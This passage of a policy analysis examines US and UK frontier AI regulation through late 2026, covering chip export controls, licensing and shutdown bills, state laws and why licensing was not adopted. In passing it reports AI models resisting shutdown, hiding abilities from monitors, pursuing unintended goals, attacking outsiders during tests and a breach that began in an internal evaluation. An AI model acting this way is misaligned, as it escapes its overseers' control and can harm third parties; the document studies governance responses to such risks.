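By late 2026 Washington was tightening the controls again. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply such chips to China, and on six other companies in Southeast Asia. Members of both parties were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, Lau and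 colleagues report. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions, but Congress had not passed them by the start of December.

Nvidia also said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. Harris and colleagues had gone further, suggesting chips with built-in technology that shows whether someone is using them for a large training run. Knowing a chip's location helps catch smugglers but does not show what the chip is doing.

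### Did the action plan influence any of this?

Officials have acknowledged the plan without endorsing it. A State Department official confirmed in March 2024 that the department had commissioned it, according to WebJosh's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a repost of a news report. The department did not tell TIME what it had decided about monitoring AI. The June 2026 order does not mention the plan, but executive orders seldom cite outside studies, so little can be inferred from the omission.

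The US institute, NIST's risk framework and the first chip controls all predate the plan, so it cannot have been their origin. The plan could have influenced the diffusion rule, which the same administration issued eleven months after receiving the plan. However, the Commerce Department had been widening its chip controls since 2022, and the diffusion rule continued that expansion. Showing that Gladstone made a difference would require evidence from inside the department.

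The later measures contain no wording distinctive enough to suggest that the plan influenced them. Neither the June order nor the Accord's four commitments mention breakout timelines, an 18-month target or an AI Observatory. The Accord's phrase "layers of controls and audits" resembles the plan's overlapping controls, but engineers and soldiers used that approach, known as defence in depth, long before Gladstone existed, and large companies commonly combine internal checks with outside audits and a board committee.

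The arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws, especially Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, better explains the June order. Mondaq attributes the administration's change of approach to these models. Harris and colleagues had warned of such models, and events supported their warning, but officials were not necessarily acting on their advice, since by 2026 the models' own developers were giving the same warning.

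The best evidence of direct influence concerns Gladstone's briefings. In a Gladstone AI press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, called the firm "instrumental in bringing DHS leadership up to speed on advanced AI". He said the team had helped the department prepare "well before the release of ChatGPT", which came out more than a year before the plan was finished. Gladstone chose the quotation to promote its work, but Bunnell was in a position to know. His account makes it likely that the firm influenced what some officials understood about AI, though he does not connect its briefings to any particular policy.

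## How close did governments come to licensing and compute limits?

Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a law requiring developers to get permission before they train or release a frontier model, and neither has capped training compute. The closest either came to licensing was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. The department withdrew the demand after 18 days. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have binding laws, but none of these requires a licence.

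### A scale of measures

Reporting rules are the weakest of these measures, and licences and compute caps are the strongest. In between are testing or audit rules, which require developers to let outsiders check their models or safety procedures, and powers to block, which let officials stop a model but allow the developer to go ahead until they do. A licensing rule makes the developer wait for approval, so the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing.

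The table places each measure by its strongest provision.

| Strength | Measure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Biden's duty to report training above 10^26 operations (2023) | Ended January 2025 |
| Reporting | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (both 2025) | Law |
| Testing or audit | Illinois' SB 315 | Law |
| Testing or audit | Energy Department testing bill (2025) | Not passed |
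| Power to block | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed |
| Power to block | EU AI Act (2024) | Law |
| Power to block | Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office (2024) | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Power to block | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | In committee |
| Between a power to block and a licence | American AI Security Act (November 2026) | In committee |
| Licence before release | Export licence for two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Withdrawn after 18 days |
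| Licence before development | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework (2023) | Never a bill |
| Compute cap | Gladstone's action plan (2024) | Never a bill |

### Licensing proposals in Congress

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the first to ask Congress for AI licensing. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license and audit companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The idea was therefore already familiar in Washington when Gladstone delivered its plan for a licensing agency five months later. But the senators' framework was only a short outline, and they did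 not turn its licensing system into a bill.

Later bills in Congress were more limited. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created a review office in the Commerce Department with power to stop companies from deploying dangerous models. It also covered advanced chips and cloud computing. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended.

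In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers above a compute threshold would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused could not deploy its model or publish the weights. The proposal was weaker than the licensing the senators had called for in 2023, because release would depend only on taking part in the tests. A licensing body could also have turned down a developer that cooperated fully.

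### The duty to report above 10^26 operations

President Biden based the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, which Harris and colleagues also suggested using for their interim rules. The act lets the President collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. That is a reasonable basis for asking a developer about its training runs, but a much weaker one for forbidding the runs.

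The order took effect before the Commerce Department had written a detailed rule. By the end of January 2024, the White House said the department had used the act to compel developers to report. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the reporting duty could only affect the next generation of models.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have to report each quarter whether they had done a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months, and whether they had a computing cluster above the separate hardware limit. The department would then send them questions about safety tests and security, which they would have 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies.

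The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule for AI developers when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act did not depend on that order, so a later president could use it to ask developers the same questions again.

### California's veto and the state laws

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required much more than reporting. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and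 the state's attorney general could have sued to stop a dangerous release, but developers would not have needed advance government approval for their models.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although a smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection has merit, since many biological design tools are small. But in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was therefore probably not his decisive objection, and the two bills differ far more in what they require above it.

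Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers. It contains no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit, but a company that breaks its published promises can be fined.

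New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. Of the three state laws, only Illinois' SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

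The European Union has gone further than these states. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can also demand access to a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Harris and colleagues used the same figure for their example cap, but under their example, training a model with more operations would have been an offence.

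### An export licence for two models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring them to any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter did not detail the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

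The Commerce Department had used such "is-informed" letters before, mainly to tell chip makers they needed a licence for particular exports to China. According to the legal site Just Security, the probable basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether this basis applied, because the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled technology that a foreign user might obtain from them.

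Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had given the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman, who three years earlier had asked Congress to introduce licensing, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers".

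*The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter the same mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the letter's effect on Anthropic, but the letter lacked nearly everything in the licensing systems that Harris and colleagues or Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. It covered two finished models from one company, set no published standard for approval and did not restrict training. Lawfare, another legal site, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

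The episode showed that officials may be able to impose a licence without a new law, at least until a court rules on it. A developer that refuses a voluntary test now has to consider that possibility, which is why HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asked how voluntary the government's reviews are.

### Review before release

Three bills introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026 would give the federal government explicit powers over frontier models. The American AI Security Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to a licence. Before releasing or substantially changing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to the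 news site MeriTalk. It would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose a company submits a model on 1 March and the NSA extends its review to 30 April. The company has to add any safeguards the agency recommends by then, but if the agency is short of staff and sends nothing, the company can release the model in May without them. Under an ordinary licence, the company would still have to wait for approval. The bill therefore works as a licence only if the NSA has enough experts to finish on time. It also leaves developers free to train any model and use it internally.

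### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is based on reporting and audits. Most of its basic duties resemble those in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same about an earlier draft. The new bill places more duties on developers as they grow, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

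| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development costs of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development costs of at least $10 billion over three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to its records and assessments |

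The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would license verifiers rather than developers. A new official in the Commerce Department would license organisations independent of the AI industry to judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking both probability and size into account. For example, a hypothetical model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass even if it had a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Harris and colleagues, who wanted a wide safety margin, would have refused such a model.

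If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and orders could be renewed only on new findings. The secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The same section would bar other federal officials from restricting frontier models on these grounds by any other route, which could make it harder to send another letter like Lutnick's.

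One weakness of the bill is that the Commerce Department could raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that the UK government estimated in 2023, abilities that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take only about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, so a developer could build a model with those abilities without any duty under the bill. But the bill's revenue and spending tests suggest that its sponsors mainly want to oversee the newest models, which a fixed threshold still covers.

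### Shutdown orders

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, revives the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

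A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as prices fall. If a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's figure. If the rent halves, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Falling prices would therefore steadily exempt models that the bill now covers, unless the Department of Homeland Security updated the definition in its yearly review.

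The department could order a company to act only after finding that an incident had occurred. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand, whereas under Gottheimer's bill a failure to answer would favour the developer.

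No shutdown order could reach copies of an open-weight model that other people run on their own computers. Lieu and Moran's bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, but that breach began in an internal evaluation, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questioned whether the bill would cover the incident that prompted it. Gottheimer's bill probably wouldn't cover it either, because OpenAI had not released the model. The FRONTIER Act would do better, since it counts any loss of control as an incident and applies to models in internal use.

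None of the three bills requires permission before training. Only the FRONTIER Act could stop a training run, and officials would first have to show an imminent danger. It is about as strong as the regulator that the Commons committee proposed for Britain, since in both cases a developer can proceed until someone intervenes.

No member of Congress has proposed a compute cap measured in operations. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when someone tries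 to shut it down.

### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new members take office in January 2027. They include Scott Wiener, who wants federal safety requirements with independent checks.

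All three bills were still in House committees in late November and will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Lieu wants his bill to pass before then. His party elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House on 18 November, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it lapses.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI, a provision aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Her new outline would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

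Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has called for national standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. Her framework is not yet a bill and does not propose licences. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that a Democratic win could make her chair of the committee again.

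A Democratic majority cannot enact any of this alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto a bill. In September he dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

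## Why were institutes and voluntary tests adopted and licensing not?

The two explanations that best fit the record are that governments adopted measures the leading AI companies would accept, and that they adopted measures that needed no new law. Scientific uncertainty, flaws in the proposed rules, changes of government and the lack of a major shock each explain less.

Almost any of these obstacles would lead a government to found a testing institute before it licensed developers, so the founding of the institutes in November 2023 does not show which of them prevented licensing. It is more useful to look at cases in which one obstacle was missing, such as a government with a large majority or a president who had just seen alarming new evidence.

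### Legal ease

A minister can set up a testing institute inside an existing department, and a company can agree to a test by signing a contract. Licensing normally needs a statute, because officials must be able to punish a developer that goes ahead without permission. If this difference explains the outcome, we would expect governments to choose measures that don't need new legislation, and a government that controls its legislature to be more willing to license.

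Consistent with this, Biden and Trump both acted through executive orders, and neither order created licences. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that Trump could not lawfully have created them in June 2026 without a new or existing law to rely on, and that the courts would have stopped him.

An institute was legally easier to set up than licensing, which explains why Britain started with one, but not why it went no further after July 2024. Labour took office that month with a large majority and a manifesto promise of binding rules, and more than two years later it still had not introduced a bill. Parliamentary time is scarce, but a government with that majority could have found enough for a short act.

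The US government also found ways to control releases without a new statute. The Just Security essay borrows an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states gain power by controlling chokepoints, the points in a network that others must pass through. The Commerce Department used export law as a chokepoint in June 2026, when it demanded a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. The White House had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving its Mythos model to more companies (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

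*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration then reportedly gave it the "green light" for a broad release in July. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival. This inference is plausible, and a company that waits for approval because it fears the consequences of not waiting is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

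But two companies' experiences did not yet amount to a system, because no law established whether the next developer had to ask. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government's voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A statute would have added published standards and a right of appeal. The difficulty of passing a statute therefore explains the form of American control better than its extent.

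### Uncertainty

If governments hold back because they know too little, one would expect them to favour research and tests while evidence is limited and move to binding rules as it improves. This fits Britain in 2023 well. The UK papers called for more research, and Sunak gave the lack of understanding as his reason for not legislating. NTIA's 2024 advice not to restrict open weights followed the same logic.

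The governments' caution may have shaped the advice they received as well as resulted from it, since each government chose what to ask for. The US government's contractor proposed licences and the British government's papers proposed no rules, yet both governments ended up with an institute and voluntary tests. If expert advice had driven policy, the US should have gone further. The comparison is rough, because the US government also received milder advice from its own agencies, but it suggests that the studies' recommendations mattered less than what officials were already willing to do.

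The evidence of danger became much stronger in 2026, when models broke into realistic test networks and some agents attacked outsiders during tests, but neither government responded with a licensing law. Some politicians rejected the warnings. Roll Call reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the industry's fears of human extinction overstated and said companies could "self-regulate". Others could still say that nobody had shown a licence would reduce the risk. No government had said in advance how much evidence would be enough, so ministers could cite uncertainty to justify waiting for as long as they wished.

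Uncertainty is not clearly a reason to wait. Harris and colleagues thought it called for a wide safety margin. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, a Lawfare article, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a government that declines to write rules in calm conditions will improvise them after an attack, under pressure and probably too harshly. The article was published on 26 May 2026, seventeen days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

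### Industry opposition and rivalry with China

If companies' opposition explains the outcome, we would expect governments to adopt what the leading developers accept and weaken what they resist. We would expect much the same if rivalry with China explains it, because politicians who fear falling behind will avoid anything that slows their own developers. The best-documented test of both explanations is an executive order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026.

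The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Kahn reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

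The draft that emerged was much milder than Hassett's idea. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, and a clause stated that the section did not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony. Officials called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

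Most accounts agree that David Sacks changed the president's mind. Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Earlier that week he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn cites Politico as reporting that Sacks then told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. In September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Wiles told colleagues Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call.

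The role of other executives is less certain. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump before he decided. Musk denied it and wrote that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Nearly everything known about the calls comes from unnamed officials. One source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) explained the decision more simply, saying Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may have given the president an argument for something he already wanted to do.

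Wiles and Bessent pressed Trump to act anyway, and on 2 June he signed a shorter order. Sacks had obtained a 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory, a source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The limit, which was the main point of dispute, cut the government's time with a model by two-thirds. Sacks then told the public that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026), but he had not won that clause as a concession, because the cancelled draft already contained it.

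The industry was divided, however. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May draft, and an OpenAI executive said in June that the company would push for compulsory evaluations, according to Just Security. By November, Anthropic was circulating its own bill. The bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company that supports regulation on these terms still has an interest in limiting the government's powers.

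Some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation also regretted the result, and by late June were calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). But opponents of oversight kept their access to the president. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia later spoke to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, Hindustan Times reported.

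Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle to licensing. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures call for some caution. But more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also asked him to require tests and approval before release. The explanation fits a few people who could reach the president better than it fits the industry or the public.

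The argument about China is hard to separate from the companies' interests, because executives use it too. Chip exports offer a partial test, since a government that cared only about the race would not let its rival buy advanced chips, whereas Nvidia profits from the sales. The administration approved large sales to Chinese customers, which suggests that commercial interests sometimes outweighed the rivalry, although it tightened the controls again in November. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that warns against vetting in the United States, points out that the Chinese government can already veto AI products. Because China's controls are partly about what models may output, they don't show how much a safety licence would burden developers, but they do show that a country can require approval and stay in the race.

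There is less evidence for this explanation in Britain. Ministers wanted growth and depended on the companies' goodwill for access to models, but no British equivalent of Sacks's call is on record.

### The case for and against licences

Governments might also have rejected licensing on its merits. If so, they would probably have avoided the measures with the worst flaws and adopted better-designed ones.

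One argument for licensing is that a developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and requiring it to show that the model is safe enough before going ahead gives it a reason to produce evidence it might otherwise never look for. Licences also bind competitors equally and apply before a developer takes an irreversible step, such as publishing weights. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even voluntary review could help the industry commercially, because banks and power companies may hesitate to use a new model if they can't tell whether it exposes them to attack.

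One objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger and becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. LawAI replies that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would then test the abilities of models above the threshold, and a named body with enough expertise would review the threshold regularly. This answers the objection fairly well for licences, but less well for a compute cap, which forbids training before there is a model to test.

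A second objection, which Greg Allen raised when Gladstone's plan appeared, is that developers of open-weight models could move abroad. Edouard Harris answered that publication is irreversible, so a government that waits may not get another chance to act. Moving to Europe has also become less attractive since then, because the EU now regulates large models. But Chinese developers publish capable models too, and an American ban would not stop people from downloading them. A ban could gain time, but how much would depend on how far foreign models lag behind.

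Licences may also protect established companies. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.4 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that spends $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose research spending exceeds $1 billion. Voluntary review may protect established companies too. Just Security warned that Trump's order could entrench the leading companies, because they would help write the framework and choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models.

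Reviews also take time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had released six frontier models in one three-month period. At that rate, a regulator that spent 90 days on each model would have an average of six under review at once, or two if it spent 30 days. More staff or shorter deadlines can shrink the queue, but a regulator in a hurry may miss something.

The most serious objection to licensing is that officials could abuse the power to refuse approval. A company whose revenue depends on approval has little choice but to meet the government's demands, including any about its model's output. The James Madison Institute raised this danger, as did Adam Thierer in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), where he worried about "politically unfavored actors". The Center for American Progress feared the same abuse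 but concluded that Congress should write the rules, with compulsory disclosure and appeals to the courts. Its answer is partly convincing. The government put pressure on Anthropic without a licensing law, and a good law could have limited that pressure, although a bad one could make it permanent.

These difficulties are real but explain little of what governments did. Legislators in California and the EU adopted compute thresholds even though they knew the thresholds would become outdated, and no national government tried a licence based on a model's abilities. The technical obstacles are also shrinking. Trump's June order set up a government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* described as scaffolding for a workable compulsory system. Trump ruled out using the benchmark for licences,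 which he would have had less reason to do if poor measurement had been the main obstacle.

### Change of government

Changes of government seem to explain only part of the outcome. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, but Biden had not introduced licensing, and voluntary testing continued under a new name. In Britain, Labour had promised more regulation than the Conservatives but left the existing arrangements in place after taking office in 2024.

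The largest change in American policy since then took place without a change of president, evidently in response to new models. Trump had set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described his White House as preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models.

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 will provide another test, since some of them want licences. The bill to ban superintelligence backed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would in effect require laboratories to get permits for "advanced" AI work, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed, though not yet in a bill, that every AI company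 should need a federal charter, as national banks do. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

### Allen's prediction and the shocks of 2026

Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME in March 2024 that he thought the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt Gladstone's proposal to outlaw training runs above a certain size. Policy at the time attached reporting and other duties to large training runs but did not forbid any, and he did not expect that to change "absent some kind of exogenous shock".

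At least two events in 2026 could count as such a shock. Mythos alarmed the Treasury and the banks in April, and the Hugging Face breach came to light in July. After Mythos, officials drafted the review order and then used export controls on Anthropic. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill soon after the breach. By mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

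None of this produced a compute cap or any federal law on frontier models. The day after Stan's article, Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote on one. The shocks led officials and legislators to consider stronger measures but did not overcome Trump's opposition to a law or the divisions in Congress.

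The record is consistent with Allen's prediction but supports it only weakly. He said that a cap would need a shock, so only a cap without a shock could have proved him wrong, and hardly anyone expected one. Existing policy also turned out to be less stable than he thought. Trump dropped the reporting duty ten months later, after an election but without a shock, though Allen was presumably thinking of a change towards stricter rules.

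The shocks may have been too small to bring about licensing. Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But this explanation can be tested only if the threshold is set in advance, because otherwise any shock that fails to produce a law can be called too small afterwards. The figures in Anthropic's draft bill, $1 billion or 50 people killed or badly hurt, could serve as the threshold. Rules weaker than licensing don't require a disaster, since the EU and California both passed binding laws before the events of 2026.

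### How the explanations compare

The table shows how well each of the six explanations accounts for seven decisions by the British and American governments. "Partly" means that the explanation accounts for some of the decision or that the evidence is limited, and a dash means that the decision has no clear bearing on the explanation.

| Decision | Legal ease | Uncertainty | Industry and China | Flaws in the rules | Change of government | Lack of a shock |
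|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK founds an institute without licensing, 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits | – | – | Fits |
| Biden chooses reporting and voluntary tests, 2023–24 | Fits | Fits | Partly | Against | – | Fits |
| Labour passes no frontier AI law, 2024–26 | Against | Partly | Partly | – | Against | Partly |
| Trump ends reporting but keeps the institute, 2025 | Partly | Against | Fits | – | Fits | – |
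| Trump signs a voluntary review order, June 2026 | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly | Against | Partly |
| Commerce demands a licence from Anthropic, June 2026 | Against | Against | Against | – | Against | Fits |
| Congress passes no law after the July breach, 2026 | Fits | Partly | Fits | – | – | Against |

Industry opposition and rivalry with China explain the decisions best, fitting four, partly fitting two and conflicting with one. The legal ease of adopting a measure also fits four decisions but conflicts with two. The lack of a shock fits three, and uncertainty fits two. A change of government explains only the end of the reporting duty Biden introduced. Flaws in the rules don't fully explain any of the decisions, though they are a good reason to prefer a licence to a compute cap.

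The ranking of the top explanations depends on a few judgements. For example, if Labour's delay had nothing to do with the companies, the industry explanation would lose almost all of its lead. The seven decisions are also not independent, since Trump's administration made three of them and many of the same people took part.

Institutes and voluntary tests may have been adopted because they were legally easier than licensing, or because industry lobbied against licensing. These explanations are especially hard to separate in Washington, where industry opposition is part of what makes a statute difficult to pass, so both usually predict the same result. They should be easier to separate in Britain, where a large parliamentary majority removes most of the legal difficulty. Britain still did not legislate, which counts against the legal explanation but does not show that lobbying was the cause.

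Uncertainty and the lack of a shock overlap as explanations because a shock is also evidence. Separating them would require a government that received alarming research without an accident, or had an accident that added no new evidence. Britain nearly provided the first case in November 2026 with the institute's letter to Burnham, but the cyberattack on a ministry came at almost the same time.
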